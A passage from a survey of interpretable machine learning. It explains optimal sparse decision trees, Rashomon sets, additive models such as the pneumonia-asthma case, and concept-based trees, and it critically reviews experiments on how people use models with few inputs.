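where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, a tree with four leaves and 20% error scores 0.24. A tree with eight leaves and 17% error scores 0.25, so the algorithm prefers the smaller one.

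Each split adds one leaf, which adds λ to the score. If both branches of a split end in leaves, the split is worth keeping only if it corrects at least 1% of all training cases, or 100 out of 10,000. A split higher up can correct fewer cases if the splits below it make up the difference. In the XOR example, a single leaf scores 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. The first split corrects nothing and raises the score to 0.52, but the two splits below it remove all the errors, and the finished tree scores 0.04.

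The penalty also limits, before training, how many columns the tree can use. If a quarter of the patients died, a single leaf that always predicts survival scores 0.25 + λ. The best tree cannot score worse than that, so it has at most 1 + 0.25/λ leaves. With λ = 0.01, it has at most 26 leaves and uses at most 25 columns, even if the table has thousands.

Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many. For ten yes-or-no columns, Hu and colleagues count about 9 × 10²⁰ trees with up to four levels. Their algorithm discards most of them without examining them. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.24, and the algorithm reaches a partial tree with five leaves, two of which it will not split further. Those two leaves misclassify 20% of all cases. Any tree that extends this one keeps those errors and has at least five leaves, so it scores at least 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the algorithm can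 skip it.

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to other measures, such as the AUC, and to columns with continuous values. Its algorithm, GOSDT, saves work by detecting when different sequences of splits lead to the same group of cases. It also considers cut-offs between neighbouring cases with the same outcome, which some earlier methods skipped. Such a cut-off cannot help on its own, but it can help in combination with a second column. Lin and colleagues constructed an example in which skipping these cut-offs lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

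An optimal tree can be much smaller than a greedy one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, reports that on the Monk 2 problem, a classic test for learning algorithms, the greedy method CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and the optimal method GOSDT produced one with 9. At that time, the best methods for finding optimal trees could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes.

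Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, made the search much faster by giving up some of the guarantee. They found that near-optimal trees tend to make greedy choices near the leaves but not near the root. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches exhaustively only through the top levels and fills in the rest greedily. Once it has chosen the top levels, it replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On records of bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. A simpler variant, LicketySPLIT, usually took about a second.

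The trees from SPLIT were about as accurate and as small as the optimal ones. SPLIT does not guarantee an optimal tree, but on the training data it never does worse than a purely greedy algorithm under the same limits. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, though the gap reached 10 on some datasets.

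### A small model of rearrest

The best-known small model of this kind comes from the debate about COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used records from Florida to predict rearrest within two years. They published their model as a list of rules, which is equivalent to this tree with six leaves:

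| Previous offences | Age | Further condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | Any | None | Rearrest |
| 3 or fewer | 18 to 20 | Male | Rearrest |
| 3 or fewer | 18 to 20 | Female | No rearrest |
| 3 or fewer | 21 to 23 | 2 or 3 previous offences | Rearrest |
| 3 or fewer | 21 to 23 | 0 or 1 previous offence | No rearrest |
| 3 or fewer | 24 or older | None | No rearrest |

The tree has five splits but uses only three columns, because it splits twice on age and twice on previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS and as models that are harder to read, such as random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. All of them were wrong in about a third of cases.

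*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) found a similar result when it compared optimal sparse trees with boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. The boosted model summed 100 trees with up to three levels of splits each, so it could contain 700 splits. On the COMPAS data, the single small trees had competitive accuracy and were sometimes more accurate on new cases. The paper's explanation is that limiting a tree's size prevents overfitting. However, rearrest is hard to predict from such records with any model, so this result is weak evidence that small trees would match larger models on problems where the data contain more predictive patterns.

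The path through a tree can also include columns that a prediction does not need. For a woman of 19 with no previous offences, the path in the table uses all three columns. But the prediction would be "no rearrest" at any age, so her sex and her record are enough to determine it.

### Many trees, equally good

The same rules can also form a tree that starts with age instead of previous offences. For a 19-year-old man with five previous offences, the tree in the table uses only the offences, while a tree that splits on age and then sex reaches the same answer without them. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) studies such trees, which differ in structure but agree on every possible input. Finding the smallest tree equivalent to a given one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but the paper shows that solvers can find it for small trees.

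More often, the trees are equally accurate but disagree about some cases. The set of all models nearly as good as the best one is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Babbar and colleagues include every tree whose score is within a fixed amount ε of the lowest score. If the best tree scores 0.24 and ε is 0.01, the set includes every tree that scores 0.25 or less. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) uses a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

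Rashomon sets can be large. RESPLIT, another algorithm by Babbar and colleagues, finds an approximate Rashomon set. With λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, it returned 1,422 trees for Spambase, a dataset for recognising unwanted email, of which 850 belonged to the true set. Most of the others narrowly missed the limit. For the COMPAS data it returned 27 trees, all of which belonged to the true set.

These numbers are partly because some columns are interchangeable. Suppose the best tree uses five columns, and each has a near-duplicate in the table, such as diastolic pressure for mean blood pressure. Choosing either column from each pair gives 2⁵ = 32 trees with almost the same score, and any of them could score best on a slightly different sample of patients.

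If a tree uses mean blood pressure but not diastolic pressure, its predictions do not depend on diastolic pressure. The tree's accuracy also shows that predicting about this well does not require diastolic pressure. Diastolic pressure may still be related to the outcome, and mean pressure is not necessarily the better explanation. A column's presence in every near-optimal tree is stronger evidence that it is necessary, but only among the columns in the table and for trees of the permitted size.

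To avoid relying on a single tree, researchers can measure how important each column is across the whole Rashomon set. Babbar and colleagues did this for sets from ten resampled versions of each dataset. Computing the full sets for the bicycle data took 14,330 seconds, while approximating them with RESPLIT took 194. On six datasets, the importance scores from the two methods correlated at between 0.93 and 1. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) checks whether a decision meets its targets under every tree in a set without listing the trees, by searching for one under which the decision would miss a target.

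### Grouping related columns

Another way to handle interchangeable columns is to treat them as a group. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) divides the columns of a table into groups, called concepts, and allows each split to use columns from one group only. Experts can define the groups, or an algorithm can group columns if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.9 in absolute value.

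They tested the idea on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, which the documentation sorts into eight groups, such as the labour market and housing. The task was to predict whether the unemployment rate would be lower than in the month before. They first trained a random forest, which was 82% accurate, and then trained small trees to imitate it. Each split in these trees can be a small checklist of conditions. An unrestricted tree from an older algorithm, TREPAN, served as the comparison:

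| Largest number of conditions per split | Unrestricted | Groups from experts | Groups from correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| 3 | 68% | 69% | 72% |
| 5 | 67% | 71% | 70% |

The figures are accuracies on new data. They varied by 4 to 11 points between test sets, so most of the differences could be due to chance. If the drop in the first row is real, the more likely cause is another rule in the algorithm, which allows each group only once on any path. Renard and colleagues say this rule is probably too strict. Grouping is not the direct cause, because a split with one condition uses only one column and so always stays within a group.

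The groups make it much easier to see that the top splits mostly use labour-market data. In the top three splits of the unrestricted tree, eight of the nine columns described the labour market, but a reader had to recognise this from the column names. Two branches of that tree used different measures of employment, which the correlations showed to be nearly interchangeable. In the tree with expert groups, the first split uses the labour-market group. This label is more stable than the choice of a single column, since swapping one employment measure for another does not change it.

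All these trees are rough explanations of the random forest, since they made the same prediction as the forest in only 65% to 76% of months. Renard and colleagues based their claim that the grouped trees are easier to understand on the judgement of economic experts.

### A curve for every column

A small tree leaves out most columns. An explainable boosting machine can keep them all, because it learns a separate function of each column and adds the results. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

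log-odds = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Each function is a sum of many small trees. The algorithm first trains a small tree using only the first column and adds a small fraction of its output to f1. It then trains a tree using only the second column to predict the remaining errors. After the last column, it returns to the first and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.

The trees for one column add up to a single curve. Suppose one tree for age adds −0.2 below 50 and +0.2 from 50 upwards, and another adds −0.1 below 70 and +0.3 from 70 upwards. Together they add −0.3 below 50, +0.1 from 50 to 69 and +0.5 from 70 upwards. A plot of these steps shows exactly how age affects the score, however many trees use age.

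Each curve can use only one column, so a model made only of these curves cannot represent interactions. The algorithm therefore looks for the pairs of columns that would most reduce the remaining errors, and adds a function of two columns for each pair. A reader can view each of these functions as a heat map. In terms of functional ANOVA, the model can then represent all the main effects and the interactions between the selected pairs, but no other interactions.

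When columns are near-duplicates, a small tree tends to choose one of them, whereas the boosting machine divides the effect between them. Suppose two columns are identical and, in each cycle, the first removes 1% of the remaining error and the second then removes 1% of what is left. The first column ends up with about 50.3% of the effect and the second with 49.7%, so each curve looks about half as steep as it would if the other column were missing. Renard and colleagues mention the same bias in feature-selection methods, where the weight of each correlated column shrinks as the group grows.

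### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known use of these curves is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The task was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A project in the 1990s had found that neural networks were the most accurate models for this task. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The project's team decided not to use the neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern and similar ones that nobody could see.

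The pattern was real, because patients with asthma often went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia. But a hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent such patients home without that treatment.

Caruana and colleagues trained an early version of the explainable boosting machine on 46 columns of data from the records of about 14,000 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. The model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the effect was visible as a separate term, which an expert could correct or remove. Similar terms appeared for chest pain and heart disease, probably for the same reason.

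Removing a harmful term after training is different from leaving its column out of the training data. If the table also contains signs of asthma, such as wheezing, a model trained without the asthma column may learn the same effect from those signs. Including the column puts more of the effect in a term that people can recognise and change.

In this case, the input was known, its name was correct and the curve was exact. But the term showed how often patients with asthma died under the care they received, not what asthma does to a patient with pneumonia. Recognising the difference required someone who knew how the hospitals treated these patients.

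In more recent tests, additive models of this kind have often matched unrestricted ones on tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models, using 20 datasets and 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This finding applies to typical datasets, and an additive model whose terms use at most two columns will still miss a strong interaction among three.

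### Trees whose splits are learned concepts

Single columns make poor splits when the data are images or text, because one pixel or one word says little. Makhija and colleagues therefore built trees in which each split is a learned concept. As in their checklist, they train with probabilities. For a tree with two levels, let p1 be the probability that the concept at the top holds, and let p2 and p3 be the probabilities for the concepts in the "no" and "yes" branches. Then

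probability of "yes" = (1 − p1) × p2 + p1 × p3.

If p1 is 0.8, p2 is 0.3 and p3 is 0.9, the result is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78.

The first test used a single tree on artificial data. Each input was two digits, and a known tree determined the label, starting with whether the first digit was even. Each learned concept was a weighted sum of the digits turned into a probability, which can represent a cut-off but not evenness. A learned tree with the same number of levels as the known tree therefore could not score perfectly.

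Some of the concepts were useless because they were true for every example or for none. Makhija and colleagues added penalties to encourage more even splits of the examples. They measured evenness by entropy, which is 1 bit for a split into equal halves and 0.47 bits for a split of 90% to 10%. They also penalized concepts that resembled one another.

| Training | AUC | Imbalance between branches (lower is better) | Evenness of the last splits (higher is better) |
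|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.880 | 5.502 | 2.755 |
| Penalty on imbalance between branches | 0.898 | 4.902 | 2.755 |
| Penalty on uneven last splits | 0.891 | 3.673 | 3.673 |
| Penalty on similar concepts | 0.933 | 5.306 | 3.648 |

Makhija and colleagues conclude that the AUC improves as the tree becomes more balanced, but the table supports this only partly. The tree with the highest AUC had branches nearly as unbalanced as the original's, and the most balanced tree had an AUC of only 0.891. The largest gain came with the penalty that makes concepts differ. Balanced splits are also not always desirable. A condition that affects 2% of patients may be the most important one in the table, and a penalty on uneven splits makes the model less likely to learn it.

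The second test combined three trees in a checklist. Each tree received one of three digits, and the label was "yes" if at least two of the three true trees gave a "yes". The AUC was only 0.65, even though each tree received exactly the right input. Restricting the inputs fixed which digit each tree used, but the model still had to learn the concepts at every split of all three trees from a single yes-or-no label. Makhija and colleagues attribute the low AUC to this weak training signal.

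### Describing a text concept with a tree

Makhija and colleagues also used trees to describe concepts that a different model had already learned. The task was to recognise medical abstracts about neoplasms (abnormal growths such as tumours). A pretrained language model processed each abstract and produced six concepts, and the checklist required three of them. The checklist was 83.2% accurate and found 62% of the positive abstracts. Based on the reported figures, about 22% of the abstracts were positive, so always answering no would have been about 78% accurate.

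Every concept could depend on the whole abstract. To find out what each concept meant, the researchers trained a separate decision tree to predict whether the concept held, based on the presence or absence of words. They took the words from the top five levels of each tree, which can contain up to 31 splits, and kept only those unique to one concept. This gave them a list of words for each concept, some counting for it and some against it.

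These trees use few words, but they only describe the concepts, which are not restricted in the same way. The language model can distinguish "carcinoma" from "no sign of carcinoma", while a tree that only records whether "carcinoma" occurs cannot. Dropping the words that the concepts share also makes them look more distinct than they are. To use the word lists as the actual concepts, a designer would have to put the trees into the checklist and measure the checklist's accuracy again.

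### Splits on weighted sums

Trees that split on one feature at a time do badly on the internal features of a neural network, where the information is spread over many correlated numbers. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) uses splits that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets most of them to exactly zero, so each split uses only some of the features.

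Their algorithm starts with a complete tree and improves one split at a time while keeping the others fixed. For each training case that reaches the split, it checks which branch gives the better prediction. It then fits a sparse logistic regression to send the cases to those branches. A split whose weights all become zero sends every case the same way, so the algorithm removes it.

Hada and colleagues used such trees to replace the final layers of VGG-16, which they had trained to recognise 16 kinds of object. The earlier layers supplied 8,192 features:

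| Classifier on the VGG-16 features | Features used | Nodes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original final layers | 8,192 | – | 6.79% |
| Sparse oblique tree, weaker penalty | 1,366 | 39 | 7.90% |
| Sparse oblique tree, stronger penalty | 408 | 31 | 9.56% |
| CART, one feature per split | 619 | 1,381 | 21.2% |

The tree with the stronger penalty has exactly one leaf for each kind of object, and its branches seem to group objects by the background of the photographs. It groups airliners with school buses and sports cars, and killer whales with container ships and bald eagles. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network may therefore misclassify an object in an unusual setting, such as an eagle on a road.

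They also tested whether the tree's features matter to the original network. Setting the features with positive weights to zero forces every image into the same branch of a split. Combining such changes along a path makes the tree assign every image to one chosen class. When they applied the same changes to the features of VGG-16, its original final layers almost always gave that class too, even though the changes essentially involved only about 200 features. This is stronger evidence than the similar error rates because it shows that the network responds to the same features in the same way.

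A decision tree that uses few features does not show what those features mean, which Hada and colleagues call an open problem. Using few features also doesn't limit which pixels the tree can depend on. The features come from a layer of VGG-16 whose receptive field is 196 pixels wide, and the images were only 64 pixels wide, so every feature can depend on the whole image.

A tree described as sparse can still use many features in each split. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán applied the method to a small network that recognises items of clothing. Their tree had 12 leaves and an error of 11.7%, about one percentage point more than the network's, but each split used between 32 and 219 of the 400 available features. A person can follow the sequence of splits but can't make sense of a split that depends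 on a weighted sum of 219 unnamed numbers.

The receptive fields in this network are smaller than the image, so one can see where a split gets its information. The split that separates bags from sneakers uses 32 features, and those with the largest positive weights come from the upper left, where a bag usually has a corner and a shoe has a gap. The network had mistaken one oddly shaped bag for a sneaker. After the researchers drew in the missing corner, both the tree and the network classified it correctly.

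## Experiments on people shown models with fewer inputs

Whether people prefer a model, can predict its output, or make better decisions with it are separate questions. For example, a teacher may like the explanation of one student's prediction without being able to say what the model would predict for another student, and a teacher who can say this may still not help more students pass. Experiments show that people predict a model's output more accurately when it has few inputs and they can see how it combines them. There is much weaker evidence that such models help people make better decisions.

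### Apartment prices from two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not fit them to the results. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. One version used only two features:

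price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One version of the model used two features of each apartment, and the other used those two plus six more, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only which features it used and what it predicted. All participants saw all eight features of each apartment. Both versions gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

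In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Four groups had a model. For each new apartment, they first guessed the model's prediction, then saw it and estimated the price themselves. A fifth group had no model. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, which made them closer to typical American prices.

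Participants who could see the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. The table shows how seeing the weights changed the average error of these guesses, in standard deviations (a measure of how much participants differed from one another). The figures were calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.63 lower | 0.76 lower |
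| Eight features | 0.18 higher | 0.31 higher |

Showing people the weights helped considerably when the model used two features but hurt slightly when it used eight. People can multiply two features by their weights in their heads, but eight are too many.

People can also answer questions about more elaborate models. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people answered five warm-up questions using a new kind of additive model, and 83.2% of their answers were correct. The study then compared the new model with an ordinary additive model that included pairs of features, but participants answered the questions on the new model first, so practice may have affected the comparison.

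### Following the model when it is right

On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow a visible two-feature model more closely than a hidden eight-feature one. In each of the first three experiments, the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant, though people in the first experiment reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

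The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a more direct measure. Participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and could revise their estimates afterwards. If u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction, then

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. Again, this weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model.

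This comparison changes the number of features and their visibility together, which can hide an effect of either. Judging from the test statistics, people who saw the weights stayed about 0.15 standard deviations further from the model in the first two experiments and about 0.15 closer to it in the third. Visibility may therefore have a small effect whose direction depends on the procedure.

Every group with a model estimated ordinary prices more accurately than the group without one. Among the groups with a model, the one that saw all eight weights was the least accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but both experiments that allowed it gave the same result.

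### Why visible weights hid the model's mistakes

The model's formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The researchers used this weakness to construct an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model prices it at

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000,

which is far too high. A model that used the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms could avoid the mistake, but this ratio is an interaction, and neither version includes it.

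People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who could not, even though the weights showed the price of a bathroom. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. The results were less consistent for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced by more than $450,000 in both versions. People who saw the weights made significantly worse estimates of its price, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction or further from it.

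Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The weights may overload people with numbers, so they overlook the odd combination of rooms. People may also anchor on a number already on the screen, adjusting their estimate too little from it. In the first two experiments, that number was their own guess of what the model would predict. Those who knew the weights correctly guessed a very high figure. Those who didn't seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower anchor.

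The third experiment fits this account. The number on the screen was the participant's own earlier estimate of the price, and seeing the weights did not detectably change how well people corrected the mistake.

The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation with 800 people and only the two-feature model. The researchers no longer asked anyone to guess the model's prediction, which removed the anchor. Half the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table shows how much closer people stayed to the model's inflated price when they could see the weights, again in standard deviations calculated from the test statistics.

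| Apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 350 square feet | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Without the warning, visible weights still did harm, so anchoring on a guess of the model's output cannot be the whole explanation. With the warning, the harm disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank for the smaller one, though the reduction for the smaller one could be due to chance. This supports the idea that people with visible weights fail to notice the unusual layout, but it doesn't establish why. There may be too many numbers to take in, or a formula that looks sensible may make people check each apartment less carefully.

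The weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who designed the experiment. They could see from the formula that extra bathrooms would cause the model to make errors, and they note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. A small visible model may therefore be more useful to someone who has time to audit it than to someone who has to judge one case after another.

### Choosing the inputs separately for each case

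The apartment-price models used the same two or eight features for every apartment. A model can instead select different features for different cases, so that each explanation is short even though the whole model uses many inputs. *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) presents two such designs under the name InterpretCC.

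In the first, called feature gating, one network examines all the features and gives each a score. Features whose scores pass a threshold stay, and the rest become zero. A second network predicts from what is left. Like the learned time windows of Johnson and colleagues, the gate is smooth during training:

gate = σ((a + g₁ − g₂) / τ)

Here a is the feature's score, σ is the sigmoid function, g₁ and g₂ are random noise, and τ controls how gradually the gate opens.

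The second design, group routing, is a mixture of experts, which is a set of networks whose outputs a gate weights and adds up. Each expert receives one group of features:

prediction = G₁ f₁(x[S₁]) + … + G_K f_K(x[S_K])

The experts fₖ are focused models, and the gate sets most of the weights Gₖ to zero after training. People define the groups of inputs. To predict whether students would pass an online course, Swamy and colleagues grouped 45 measures of behaviour in three ways: by the research papers that proposed them, by learning patterns such as effort and regularity, and by categories that the language model GPT-4 suggested. For text, they assigned words to the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books.

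Feature gating used about 10% of the 45 measures for each student, or four to five. It used 40% of the 30 features in a breast cancer dataset and 60% of the words in film review extracts, which average only about seven words. In group routing, the number of active groups can vary by case. For one student, the model used a single group, "proactivity", which combines how many videos the student watched ahead of schedule with how late they watched the others.

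The table compares accuracy with that of an unrestricted network. For the courses, accuracy means balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among students who passed and the accuracy among those who failed.

| Task | Unrestricted | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course on signal processing | 82.8% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Course on geographic data | 73.0% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| Course on household water | 73.9% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
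| Course on African cities | 74.9% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Breast cancer | 89.7% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Film reviews | 91.1% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| Artificial data | 86.7% | 89.5% | 89.5% |

Only feature gating on breast cancer was significantly worse than the unrestricted network. Some of the gains come from small test sets. Swamy and colleagues held back a tenth of each dataset for testing, about 57 patients for breast cancer and 45 students for geographic data, so the advantages of group routing on these tasks amount to roughly three or four people.

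For each course, the last column also shows whichever of the three groupings did best. Averaged over the four courses, the unrestricted network scored 76.2%, compared with 75.1% for grouping by research paper, 77.1% for grouping by learning pattern and 78.0% for grouping by GPT-4's categories. (Except for the GPT-4 grouping, the averages printed in the paper are half a point higher than its individual results imply.) Restricting each expert to one group lowered scores little or not at all here, and GPT-4's groups worked about as well as those from the research literature.

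### What a gate can conceal

InterpretCC restricts the inputs to its experts but not to its gate, which receives every feature. Suppose the gate uses the quiz expert for students who log in at weekends and the video expert for everyone else. Two students with identical quiz results and video habits can then get different predictions because of their weekend logins, which would appear in neither explanation. The model of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola has the same problem because its concept weights also depend on the whole input.

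Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the gate is a black box. They argue that users want to know which features the model used, not why it selected them, and that an interpretable gate would be possible. But if the selection depends on a feature, that feature helps determine the prediction.

Afchar and Hennequin (2020), in *Making Neural Networks Interpretable with Attribution*, had already built a mixture of experts over feature subsets with a stricter gate. They worked at the music-streaming company Deezer, where one task was to predict whether a listener would skip a song. Each expert reports its own confidence gᵢ, a number from 0 to 1, based only on its own features. The model favours small subsets, because an expert's weight depends on how unsure the experts with smaller subsets of the same features are:

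weight of expert i = gᵢ × product of (1 − gⱼ) over all subsets Sⱼ contained in Sᵢ

If the expert on genre has a confidence of 0.8 and the expert on mood has a confidence of 0.5, an expert that uses both can have a weight of at most (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. The final prediction is the weighted average of the experts' predictions. Features outside an expert's subset cannot change its weight, but they can change its share of the average by changing other experts' weights. Afchar and Hennequin report accuracy close to that of unrestricted networks.

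### Ratings from 56 teachers

To find out whether people like such explanations, Swamy and colleagues recruited 56 teachers online. The teachers saw predictions for four students in the signal-processing course, each with explanations from four models: a neural additive model, a self-explaining network of the kind that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed, and the two versions of InterpretCC. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on usefulness, trustworthiness, completeness, conciseness and whether it helped them give the student feedback.

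Feature gating had the highest overall score (3.78), followed by group routing (3.41), the self-explaining network (3.38) and the additive model (3.20). Feature gating scored significantly higher than the self-explaining network and the additive model on every criterion except completeness, where the self-explaining network had a slightly higher average. Group routing scored only negligibly higher than the self-explaining network, so using fewer inputs was not enough by itself to improve the teachers' ratings noticeably.

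The explanations also differed in ways unrelated to the number of inputs. For feature gating, teachers saw how a student's behaviour developed over four weeks, next to curves for the average passing and failing student. For the additive model, they saw bars for 15 of its 180 inputs, with no information about the student's own behaviour. Teachers may have been responding to the comparison with other students rather than to the shorter list of features. Swamy and colleagues say their choice of presentation may have influenced the ratings.

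The text shown with feature gating also stated that the model "only used these features to make the prediction". The second network used only those features, but the gate also used others, so the teachers judged trustworthiness partly on an inaccurate description. They never learned whether the predictions were correct. The study did not test whether they could predict the model's output or give students better help, so its results are evidence only about preference.

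### Additive models and the choices people make

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) measured decisions directly in a preregistered experiment, described in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from six features, such as temperature and time of day, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could get help from an additive model with an average error of about 80 bicycles. Half of them saw the model's curve for each feature before the task began.

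Seeing the curves made little difference to whether people used the model. Of those who had to choose, 63.9% chose the model after seeing the curves and 60.2% chose it without them (p = 0.72). The average error was 108.8 bicycles with the curves and 115.9 without, a difference that was also not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect this small, so a slight benefit remains possible.

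Letting people change the model's predictions had a larger effect. When people could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. Their average error was also lower (109.5 bicycles, compared with 128.3). People in both groups would have done better on average by using the model's predictions unchanged.

Participants saw the curves only once, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. An experiment in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) tested whether explanations work better when they fit the user. It adapted the additive model to each participant's preferences and asked participants to write down insights from it. Personalisation did not significantly change the quality of the insights, or how useful and easy to use participants found the model.

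### Concepts that people can check and edit

The most direct evidence on concept models comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, 705 people classified either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Each concept bottleneck model used six named concepts, such as "time pressure" for an email or "striped chest" for a bird. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on eight of every ten.

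| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support were significantly better than none in the email experiment, but only the two that included concepts were significantly better than none in the sparrow experiment. Showing the concepts was not significantly better than showing the answer alone in either experiment. This comparison isolates the benefit of the concepts.

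When the model misclassified an email, people answered correctly 68% of the time when they saw its concepts and 55% of the time when they saw only its answer (p = 0.047). The apartment experiment found the opposite, possibly because a concept such as "time pressure" points readers to something they can check in the email, whereas the price the model assigns to a bathroom is a fact about the model. The email result was barely significant, and the sparrow experiment found no significant difference on the model's errors.

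People edited concepts more often when the model had got them wrong. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where the concepts are more a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. Answers about sparrows were correct more often with an edit (88%) than without (79%), but answers about emails were not (82% and 83%).

About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. After Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow experiment, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% with the answer alone (p = 0.049). This compares people who chose to make an effort with a group from which no one was excluded. Bogani and colleagues think this selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But effort may matter more for an unfamiliar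 bird than for an email, so selection could still explain the whole gain.

None of these concepts had restricted inputs, because a pretrained network converted the whole email or photograph into a list of numbers and every concept's classifier could use the entire list. The experiments therefore test whether named concepts help people, not whether it helps to know which inputs a concept depends on. The retinal screening study did use a model with restricted inputs, but didn't compare it with an unrestricted one. To measure the effect of the restriction, researchers would have to give people two models with the same concepts and the same accuracy, only one of which has restricted inputs. They would also have to tell participants which inputs each concept can use, then compare their decisions when the model predicts a concept incorrectly.
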